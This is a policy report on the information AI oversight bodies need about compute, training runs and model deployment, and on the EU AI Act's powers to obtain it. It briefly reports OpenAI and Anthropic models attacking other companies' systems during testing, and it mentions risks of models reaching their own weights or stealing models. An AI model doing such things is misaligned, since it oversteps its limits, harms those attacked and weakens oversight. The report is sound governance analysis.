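# What AI oversight bodies need to see of computing power and model deployment, and how they can get it

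## What an oversight body needs to know about compute and deployment

AI oversight bodies are public authorities that supervise the companies building advanced AI, or that test those companies' models for a government. They are at a disadvantage because private companies do most of the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and hold most of the information about it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for regulators, points out that authorities often depend on what AI companies report about themselves, and that those companies have growing incentives to obscure the results.

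An authority knows what companies publish, what they have to report, and what its own staff can find out. Publication comes late. Until recently, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), governments learned of a new leading model when its developer announced it, or somewhat earlier if the developer chose to tell them. It is also hard for an authority's staff to investigate a model themselves. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that by May 2026 the European Commission had held four or five meetings with the US developer Anthropic about Mythos, the model behind that spring's alarm over cyberattacks, and still had no access to it. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying the German news site Heise, reported that the Commission was building secure test environments so that it would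 not have to rely on developers' statements alone, but the Commission will still need access to the models it wants to test.

Four bodies matter most in Europe and the United States. The EU AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises companies that put general-purpose models on the European market. It has had enforcement powers over them since 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, tests models under voluntary agreements and has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In May 2026 CAISI said it had done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models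 for the British government, and had tested Mythos directly while the Commission was still in talks. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the export controls on advanced AI chips. *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) called for a larger BIS budget for this work.

### Training, running and counting

A present-day AI model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, the developer runs huge amounts of text or other data through the network on thousands of specialised chips and repeatedly adjusts the weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development, where "compute" means computing power and the chips that supply it. Training compute is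 counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single pieces of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The total for a training run grows with the number of weights, the volume of data and the number of times the developer reuses that data.

An official who knows the size of a cluster, the total FLOP planned for a training run and the start date can work out roughly when the model will be ready. Suppose a cluster holds 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieving 40 per cent of that in practice. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 such chips, the same run takes most of a year.

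Inference means running the trained model to produce answers, code or actions. Sastry and colleagues note that inference across all users generally takes many times as much computing power as training did, yet a single user can do a lot with very little hardware. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model and cheaply alter it, including in ways that make it less safe.

Deployment means putting a model to use, either by offering it to customers (public deployment) or by using it inside the company that developed it (internal deployment). Internal deployment often happens before a public release or without one. Sastry and colleagues think some risks may be worse inside the company, where a model may have easier access to private code and even its own weights. Much of the literature counts a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the developer can use it.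 In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not the company also sells it. This broader definition is better for oversight, because under the narrower one a model would stop counting as internally deployed on the day of its release, even though it was still doing the same research inside the company.

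A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies, such as a duty to notify an authority or to test the model. Developers have to plan their compute before a training run begins, so a threshold lets scrutiny start early, whereas a model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. Mondaq's *Commission Seek AI Guideline Guidance* reported that the Commission's preliminary view in 2025 was that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the best metric for legal certainty. How well training compute still tracks risk is disputed.

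### Where the idea came from

The case for collecting such facts systematically took shape in 2021, when Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They observed that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but had nothing comparable for AI and relied on occasional meetings of experts, which were too slow. They wanted governments to build their own capacity to track deployed systems, research progress and the inputs to both, including compute. For some kinds of model, they argued, training compute directly affects how much good or harm the model can do, so monitoring where large amounts are in use would give early warning of who is likely to build highly capable systems.

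Under the proposal, governments would monitor AI mostly from outside the companies. According to a footnote, officials would have no privileged access to corporate information and would examine products on the market with no more access than an ordinary customer. They would measure compute by reading research papers, which works only while companies publish the figures. By 2024, Sastry and colleagues found that company publications often left them out, though an outsider could usually tell roughly which companies had a lot of compute.

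The 2023 proposals sought information directly from companies. In response to a White House consultation, Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford proposed that developers report training runs above a threshold and that compute providers identify their very large customers. They suggested starting with a voluntary pilot in which companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would share information before and during both training and deployment. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, by Mulani and Whittlestone, set out a similar pilot for Britain. Whittlestone, who had co-written the 2021 proposal, had thus moved on from market observation. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and since revoked, made part of this mandatory. Companies had to report the existence, location and total computing power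 of large clusters, give notice before a frontier training run and share the results of safety tests.

Sastry and colleagues then called this aim "visibility", meaning the ability to understand how actors use, develop and deploy AI, and which actors matter most at the frontier. They described four ways to achieve it: estimates from public information, mandatory reports from developers and cloud platforms, an international register of AI chips, and monitoring of computing jobs by methods that keep their content private. A month later, Heim and colleagues detailed the role of cloud platforms, modelling it on banks and airlines, which already keep customer records and verify customers' identities.

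### Five questions and the decisions behind them

Whittlestone and Clark foresaw that this effort could fail if a government set up a measurement office but didn't use its figures to make decisions. Each question below is therefore paired with the decision that depends on the answer.

| Question | Decision it serves | Data item | How fresh | Total or named record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could train a frontier model? | Whom to supervise | Large clusters: owner, site, capacity, main users | Quarterly, and when a large cluster opens | Totals for national planning; names above a size limit |
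| What is being trained, and when will it finish? | When to test, and with how many staff | Developer, planned and accumulated FLOP, start and expected end | Before the start, then on any major change | Named record for each run |
| Which models are running, where and at what scale? | Which safeguards to check; what to shut down in an emergency | Model version, place of operation, tasks, autonomy, share of inference | Monthly average for shares; capability scores at each major update or every 90 days | Totals for scale; named record for each frontier model |
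| Who can use the model or copy its weights? | Whether a restriction or recall would work | Access tiers, staff numbers and seniority, holders of weights | On any change | Counts for users; names for holders of weights |
| What incidents have occurred? | Whether to warn, restrict or investigate | Model, time, cause, victims, response | At once, with updates | Named record; totals later, for trends |

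Charnock and colleagues propose the one-month and 90-day intervals for internally deployed models. The other intervals are based on how fast each fact changes and how soon the decision is due.

A quarterly list of clusters can be slightly out of date without doing much harm, because clusters take a long time to build. But most AI development runs on rented chips, as Sastry and colleagues stress, so a list of owners mainly shows the companies that rent them out. An oversight body also needs a list of their largest customers. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, includes hardware stockpiles among the things companies should have to report, alongside capabilities and incidents. Anonymous totals are enough for dividing up public research computing.

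An oversight body needs to know about each large training run and when it will take place. A national total for compute cannot distinguish one enormous run, which calls for a team of testers, from a thousand modest ones. Heim and colleagues argue that the two properties of a computing job that matter for oversight are its type (training or inference) and the compute it has consumed, and that cloud platforms could establish both largely from non-confidential information they already hold. Timing is harder, because on the arithmetic above, a developer with 100,000 chips could start and finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run between two quarterly filings. Notice before the start would avoid this, and including the expected end date would let the oversight body schedule its testers.

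Charnock and colleagues drew up the most detailed list of what to disclose about models in use, written for internal deployment. They propose that developers disclose the kinds of task their models perform, whether the models typically run without human steering for seconds or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. They also ask what share of the company's internal inference goes to these models, averaged over the month before publication. A rising share can be a sign that the company is automating its own research, and it would be visible before any product appeared.

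Developers have reasons to resist disclosing how they divide their compute. The split reveals their strategy, and public figures showing a sharp turn towards internal use might push competitors to do the same. Charnock and colleagues answer that regulators could receive the detail in confidence while the public gets a summary. This addresses the concern about competitors but does less for a company worried about how the regulator itself will react, and they concede that this worry will remain.

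How much an authority can do with its other powers depends on who has access to a model. etailment reports that, in extreme cases, the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Such an order can stop the model if the developer holds the only copy of the weights. Once others hold copies, an order to the developer doesn't stop those copies from running. An authority therefore needs to know by name who holds the weights, but it needs only a count of the millions who type questions into a chatbot.

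Collecting names also creates a risk, partly for the authority itself. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator holding all this information in one place would be a uniquely attractive target for commercial and state espionage, and that even staff moving from the regulator to a competing firm could do damage. This is a practical reason to collect only a total when that is enough for the decision.

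### Routine reports, answers on request and urgent notice

Routine reports suit facts that change slowly or that officials need to compare over time. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Charnock and colleagues object that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models specifies what information about internal deployment developers should disclose. Two companies could therefore both comply while submitting reports that officials can't compare.

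Other details can stay with the company until an authority has a reason to ask. The AI Office can then send a request for information, a formal demand that states its legal basis and purpose, sets a deadline and warns of fines for false or incomplete answers. Heim and colleagues favour a similar approach for cloud platforms, which in many cases would keep records and hand them over only on a lawful demand, though a large training run might justify a report without one. This reduces paperwork, but it works only if the records exist and officials know there is something to ask about. *The Closing Window* describes a case where they don't know, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before officials learn it exists. Employees can sometimes alert officials, and the Commission has opened a confidential channel for them, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s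 stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

Incidents require urgent notice because a report at the end of the quarter would come too late to protect anyone. Companies must now report them to the EU immediately, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that their models had attacked other companies' systems during testing, and both told the Commission before they told the public. Officials called these briefings voluntary and expected more information to follow, so the first notices were incomplete. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and it sent its first formal requests for information late that month.

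## Who holds the information

A formal request for information works only if it goes to a company that has the relevant record, and no company has every record. If a developer trains a model on 100,000 rented chips and then releases it, half a dozen or more other companies take part between the chip order and the first customer's question. Each records what it needs to bill customers, honour warranties and keep its machines running. An authority that wants more than that has to require it by law.

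| Holder | Records from ordinary business | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Orders, shipments, serial numbers, warranty claims | Who has the chips after a resale, and what they compute |
| Foundry | Chips made for each designer | Who buys the finished product |
| Server maker or reseller | Machines built, chips fitted, buyer, delivery address | Where the buyer later moves the machines, or to whom it rents them |
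| Data-centre operator | Power, floor space, cooling, tenants | The tenant's own customers and the kind of work they run |
| Cloud platform | Customer identity, bills, chip-hours, cluster layout | Code, data and purpose; what the customer runs elsewhere |
| Developer | Training logs, test results, access to weights, internal use | What happens to weights that others have downloaded |
| Model host | Uploads, downloads, accounts, traffic for models it runs itself | Use of a model after download |
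| Business that builds on the model | Its users, their tasks, their complaints | How the developer trained or changed the model |

### From the chip order to the data centre

A chip designer such as Nvidia draws up the circuits and takes customers' orders, and a foundry manufactures the chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, about 90 per cent according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief written at the end of 2024 or later. TSMC's order book could give an authority a good estimate of world supply, broken down by designer, but it wouldn't show who ended up with the chips.

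Nvidia has the largest share of the AI chip market of any designer, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, which gives no percentage. Nvidia's sales records leave out the chips that its biggest customers now design for themselves. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Google had nearly 100 outside customers for its own AI chips by November 2026. By then, Microsoft's Maia 200 chip was running the company's Copilot assistant, and Microsoft plans to install several gigawatts of Maia chips from 2027.

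A chip's designer often knows only who bought it first. That buyer may be a server maker, which builds the chips into machines and sells those to a reseller, which sells them again. Each company has an invoice for its own sale, so tracing one chip means collecting every invoice in the chain, and any company can break the chain by keeping poor records or lying. The UN board points out that a developer can also defeat checks based on tracing shipments by renting capacity in another country, since even a complete set of invoices shows where the chip is but not where its user is.

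The seller also has an interest in what officials do with the trail. The US Commerce Department, the parent of BIS, had been looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company buying advanced Nvidia chips. According to The New York Times' *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), the case moved to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. The contact may not have caused the move, but it shows a chip seller taking an active interest in an inquiry into one of its customers, which is a reason to compare a seller's records with someone else's.

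AI chips can measure their own activity, such as how busy their cores are and how fast data moves through their memory. These readings, called telemetry, go first to whoever operates the machine. After selling a chip, a designer such as Nvidia gets them only if the operator shares them. Some proposals would partly change this by having chips report their location.

The data-centre operator provides the building, power and cooling. It may own the machines inside or rent space to companies that do. If each chip and its share of the server draw about one kilowatt, the developer's 100,000 chips need 100 megawatts, which the operator could not overlook. The EU already collects some of this information for environmental reasons. Heim and colleagues describe a directive under which data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report their power capacity, energy consumption,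 data traffic and use of waste heat. At one kilowatt per chip, that threshold is equivalent to about 500 chips, so the rule covers very small AI sites as well as many that do no AI work. The reported data don't identify tenants or distinguish training from web hosting. An AI oversight body could use them to find large sites, but would then have to ask who is using each one.

An oversight body would have to ask for chip counts often. Amazon's chief executive told investors in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). At that pace, Amazon adds 100,000 chips in about 16 days. Buildings take years to plan, but the number of chips inside them can change a lot between quarterly reports.

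### What a cloud platform records

Our developer doesn't own its chips, so the next company it deals with is a cloud platform. Three companies have most of this market. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates of worldwide revenue shares for July to September 2026, which give Amazon 26 per cent, Microsoft 19 and Google 16. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026), using the same data, lists Oracle and Alibaba at 4 per cent each, SpaceX with its AI business xAI at 3, and Anthropic and the specialist AI cloud CoreWeave at 2 each. These are shares of all cloud infrastructure, of which AI services make up about a third, so shares of AI computing alone could differ. They also measure revenue, so they don't count the chips a company uses itself.

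Three requests would reach platforms with 61 per cent of the market. Heim and colleagues used published privacy policies and interviews with six providers to work out what those platforms could hand over. A platform can be surer of how much a customer computed than of who the customer is. Customers supply names, billing addresses, bank details and sometimes identity documents, and the platform logs the network addresses and devices they connect from. A determined customer can fake much of this. Billing records are much harder to falsify because the platform itself counts the chips it assigns and the hours they run. Platforms also monitor power use and the traffic between machines to keep the service running, and some record how busy each chip is. A customer could distort these readings by changing how its software runs, though this would probably slow the work.

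A computing platform usually doesn't know what a customer's computation was for. Platforms typically design their services so that they can't keep or inspect a customer's code, data or training settings. They can infer some things about the type of job from billing data, but not which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues found no way for a platform to check such things without looking directly at the customer's code and data.

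A platform also sees only the work that a customer brings to it. If a developer rents from three platforms, none of them can calculate its total use. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large training runs needed chips in one place, which made it difficult to split a single run across platforms. Inference is much easier to split because each copy of a model can run on its own. An authority that wants a developer's total would need the same figures from every platform, counted in the same way.

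Another limit is that platforms keep records only as long as the law or their own business requires. An official who asks about a training run a year later may find the bills but not the detailed readings. Confidentiality is a weaker reason for not providing records, at least customer records, because platforms already share some of these with other companies for fraud prevention and marketing.

### What developers, hosts and customers know

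The developer has by far the most complete record. Its training logs record what data the model has processed, how much compute the run has used, and where it failed and restarted. The developer also holds the results of its own tests and knows which internal teams use the model and for what. While the weights remain private, only the developer can say who is able to copy them. Under the usual division of labour that Heim and colleagues describe, the platform secures the building, the hardware and the network, while the customer decides which of its own staff can access which files. A platform could therefore tell an authority that a cluster was secure without knowing whether 20 people or 2,000 could copy the weights.

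Only the company holds most of this information. The main exception is the quantity of compute, which the developer logs and the cloud platform records separately for billing. An official can therefore check the developer's figure against a record the developer didn't write. If the developer reports a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the platform bills for enough chip-hours to perform 10²⁶, the official can ask about the difference. The explanation may be innocent, since the developer might have used the rest for experiments or for serving customers.

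Once the model is on sale, how much the developer can see depends on how it is sold. If customers send their questions to the developer's own servers, the developer can measure use closely. Google, for example, counts tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. According to its figures for the autumn of 2026, which IT Masters Mag reported, software that connects directly to Google's models was processing almost 32 billion tokens a minute. More than 2,600 customers had each used at least 100 billion tokens over 12 months through its Gemini Enterprise service, and about 75 had used at least 10 trillion. An authority could ask Google for the names of those 75 or so customers to learn where business use is heaviest.

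Token counts measure volume, though, and a bank and a fraudster can use similar amounts. The business that builds a product on the model is more likely to know what it is being used for. A company that sells a medical assistant, for example, knows that its users are doctors, what they ask, and which answers led to complaints. It may well be the first to notice harm, but it can't tell whether other businesses have had the same problem. If the model's behaviour changes suddenly, it may have to ask the developer why.

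If the developer publishes the weights instead, its usage records stop at the download, because copies on other people's machines need not send any data back. The model host has records of uploads, downloads and accounts, as well as traffic data for the models it runs for others. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one copy can serve a million people or never be used.

### When the developer owns the data centre

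All of this assumes that the developer and the cloud platform are different companies, which keep separate records for different reasons, so an authority can compare the two. But Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed, in data centres it runs, and also rents computing capacity to others. When Google trains a model for itself, there is no customer to identify and no outside invoice. It will have internal records, probably very good ones, of which team used which chips, but the same management is responsible for those records and for the model.

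This arrangement is now common. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest platforms, all build their own models, as Shivam describes. Developers are also becoming cloud providers. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud providers for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. Synergy's chief analyst told TelecomTV that AI labs had become "both partners and competitors" of the established platforms. Anthropic also has partnerships with Amazon and Google for computing power, so it can be the customer in one set of records and the supplier in another.

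Heim and colleagues foresaw part of the problem. They wanted any duties on compute providers to cover companies that use their own computing power only internally, so that a developer couldn't escape by saying it had no customers. That would oblige Google to keep the records and produce them on demand, but the records wouldn't be independent of the developer, and that independence was the main attraction of using cloud platforms as intermediaries.

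Other companies still hold some evidence. The foundry knows how many chips it made, the electricity supplier knows how much power the site drew, and Broadcom, which designs processors with Google, has its own figures. Together these put an upper limit on how much the company could have computed, but the limit is of little help when the fleet is very large. Under the assumptions used earlier for the 29-day training run, a company with a million such chips could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time on a tenth of them, while the rest were used to answer customers' questions. The site's electricity use would look the same as in any other month. To learn how the company divided its chips, an authority needs internal records and some way to test them.

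A developer that rents from a close partner falls in between. The partner bills the developer for computing power, but it may also sell the developer's models or have invested in the developer, so it has less reason to report an awkward discrepancy than a neutral provider would.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia, at the chip end of the chain, has agreed to buy a company at the other end, Hugging Face, which runs the best-known public site for sharing AI models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the $12.93 billion deal on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). The deal has not closed. In early December, Shivam described it as a proposed acquisition that needed regulators' approval and was expected to be completed in the first half of 2027.

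According to Huang, more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies use it to find, adapt and deploy AI. If Nvidia's purchase goes through, the largest seller of AI chips will also hold the upload and download records of a main distribution point for open models. UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*, citing CNBC, reports that Hugging Face also sells software tools to organisations working with proprietary systems, including chipmakers, so the purchase would make Nvidia a supplier to some of its competitors.

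Nvidia already owns companies that make software for managing computing power. NDTV reports that it bought SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers, in December 2025, and that it has acquired Run:ai, which makes software for using AI chips more efficiently. This doesn't give Nvidia a copy of every customer's records, because customers can run the software on their own machines. Nvidia also develops models. Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* describes its newest model family and reports that Nvidia has committed more than $100 billion over five years to its own data-centre and cloud capacity, with a growing share going to train open models.

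Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could let an oversight body find out with a single request who bought the chips and who downloaded the models, and Nvidia could in principle match the two lists. But a company with a commercial interest in both chips and models would then control both sets of records. In his announcement, Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that users won't need Nvidia hardware, but he does not commit to keeping the two companies' customer records separate.

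The US Justice Department is examining the deal as a competition matter. According to NDTV, its officials have asked whether Nvidia would capture a fundamental distribution point for AI and how it might use the platform to harm rivals. Such questions don't imply wrongdoing and may lead to no action. The review isn't designed to protect an AI regulator's access to information, so approval on competition grounds would not settle who may see the download records or on what terms.

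## The view that developers should report: the European Union's powers

Asking a developer is the most direct way to learn what it is doing, since only the developer has full records of a model's purpose, test results and internal use. The developer is also easy to hold responsible, because an authority can fine it for making a false statement about its own model. If a reseller, a data-centre operator and a cloud platform each supply part of an answer, the whole can be wrong without any of them being at fault.

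Requesting records also takes little work for the authority, because the company gathers them. This matters for the EU's AI Office, which has limited staff. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported in July that the office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 people on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

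The EU's AI Act is the fullest legal version of this approach. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", the company that puts the model on the EU market, usually the developer. These duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, and models already on the market by then have extra time to comply. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus. While that law was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained that the proposed delay to the rules on high-risk AI systems would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

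### Notices, files and incident reports

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the whole EU, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can change this figure and has been reviewing it. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

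Which of those two events starts the two-week period affects how much warning officials get. The developer with 100,000 chips from the earlier example would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the third day of its run. If it waited until then and took the full two weeks, its notice would arrive on about day 17 of a 29-day run to 10²⁶ FLOP, leaving officials 12 days to prepare. But the developer would know from its plans that the run would pass the threshold, so its two weeks should start before the run does.

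The notice has to show that the model meets the threshold. It doesn't have to include the cluster's location or the run's end date, so officials who want to schedule testers must ask for them. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law-journal article, explains that the provider can contest the result by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission can also classify a model on other grounds, such as its number of parameters, its benchmark results or its reach in the EU market.

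Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation, and Annex XI lists the contents. In the Act as passed in 2024, the list includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, its release date, the origin of its training data, the training time, the energy consumed and the compute used for training (in FLOP, for example). For a model with systemic risk, the provider must also document its testing methods and results. All providers must keep the documentation up to date, but they have to hand it over only when an authority asks.

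The Act therefore gives the AI Office no regular series of compute figures to compare over time. The list also leaves out the compute used to run a model after training, and how the company divides its chips between customers and its own research. That division was one of the more revealing figures in the disclosure list that Charnock and colleagues drew up.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties apply even to models released under an open licence (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026), although open models without systemic risk can be exempt from some of the paperwork.

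### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act gives little detail on the form these documents should take or how soon an incident report is due. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of that detail. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

The Code's transparency chapter contains a standard form for the Article 53 documentation, and another chapter deals with copyright. In the safety and security chapter, providers of models with systemic risk agree to send the AI Office their risk management framework and, around the time they put a model on the market, a report on that model. The report covers the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards, and how the company has used it, including to develop or evaluate other models.

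The same chapter sets deadlines for the first report of an incident. A company has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. It has ten days after a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The report on each model is the closest thing in the EU's system to a regular disclosure about deployment, but it is tied to the model's release. A company that uses a model internally for six months before selling it could wait until the end of that period to send the report. One line about internal use also lets each company decide how much to write, and Charnock and colleagues make the same complaint about the Code.

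According to Soares, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. Meta still has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. This makes more work for the AI Office, which can compare the signatories' forms with one another but has to assess Meta's documents separately.

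### Requests for information and access to the model

Most of what the AI Office learns will depend on what it asks for. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, the Commission may demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. The Act's scientific panel, which has 60 experts according to Arab48, can also ask the Commission to send a request.

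The phrase "any additional information" in Article 91 is broad enough to cover chip counts, cloud contracts or a breakdown of internal use, but the information has to help the Commission judge whether the provider it asks is complying with the Act. The Commission would have trouble justifying a request for a list of a company's clusters if it wanted the list to forecast who might train the next frontier model or to plan Europe's electricity supply.

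If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can examine the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. Either way, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can bring in outside experts. It can also demand access to the model through an API (the connection other software uses to reach the model) or other technical means, including source code.

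The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the details. Access can extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the company's own employees can see. Officials may also inspect and change the system's internal state while they interact with it. The Commission sets the deadline and can specify how fast the connection must be, so a company can't comply by offering one that is too slow for serious testing. It can also order the company to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, a developer could learn which dangers officials were looking for and prepare the model for the next round of tests.

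The Commission can now set a deadline and fine a provider that misses it, powers it lacked when it was negotiating with Anthropic over Mythos in May.

The implementing regulation also covers information that companies share in real time or close to it, with the Commission deciding the method and duration. Officials could then watch a figure such as the share of compute going to internal use as it changed, without waiting for the next letter. But the provision covers only how companies transmit the data, so the Commission would still have to use one of its other powers to obtain them.

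### Secrecy and penalties

Companies will answer more fully if they trust the authority with the answers. Article 78 obliges the Commission and everyone who works on its cases to protect trade secrets and source code. In the 2024 text, officials may ask only for data that are strictly necessary for their task, and they must secure the data properly and delete what they no longer need. These rules partly address the concern of Sastry and colleagues that a regulator's files would attract spies. They also make it harder to keep a long record of the industry's compute, because officials would have to show that they still need the old figures.

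The hardest case is when a company accused by the Commission wants to see evidence that may include a competitor's secrets. Under the implementing regulation, the accused company receives the documents with the secrets removed. Only named lawyers and experts from outside the company can read the full versions, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. According to Mondaq, the same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a request, answers it misleadingly or obstructs an evaluation. Under Article 91, a provider's lawyers may write the reply, but the provider remains fully responsible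 for any errors in it.

Losing time on the market may threaten some companies more than a fine. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, on an initial finding that the provider has broken the law. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, who expects orders to correct problems to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks a company that has to stop using a system until it can prove compliance could suffer more than it would from a one-time fine.

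### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but this can't be right, because two articles published on 26 August already mention the requests. In an interview in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a spokesman who said the requests had gone out. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published the following weekend, which The Star quotes in *EU questions dozens of companies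 using new AI powers* (2026).

There is also some confusion over whether the companies had to reply. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also called them simple requests, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. In some areas of EU law, a "simple request" is one that a company may decline to answer, unlike a formal decision. According to Mondaq, the AI Act makes this distinction in Article 75, which covers certain AI systems, the products built on models. The distinction does not appear in Article 91, which covers the models, and under that article the provider "shall supply the information requested".

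So the recipients had a legal duty to answer, whatever the letter was called. The Commission may still be slow to penalize companies that don't reply. Euractiv reports that it could send such a company a second request, and could fine the company if it ignored that one too.

The requests covered safety and copyright. On safety, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models, and the buildings and machines that house them, to prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. On copyright, the Commission wrote to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions.

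None of the published accounts mentions a question about compute, the location of clusters or the scale of internal use. The Commission may have asked about these things without saying so. Its public statements suggest that it first used its new power to check whether companies take good care of their models, and left for a later round the facts about compute that it could also request under Article 91.

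The Commission hasn't published the number of developers that it questioned about safety. Regnier spoke of more than 30 companies across safety and copyright, while Euractiv and Mondaq say more than 30 received copyright questions. These figures are compatible if most of the companies that received safety questions also received copyright questions, or if only a few companies received safety questions.

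The Commission also declined at first to name any recipients. Borak reports that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia, and cash.ch later named OpenAI and Anthropic in a headline. Virkkunen said that some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months, so a company's absence from the list does not show whether its record is good or bad. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab48, which reported no findings or penalties.

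### Models that never leave the company

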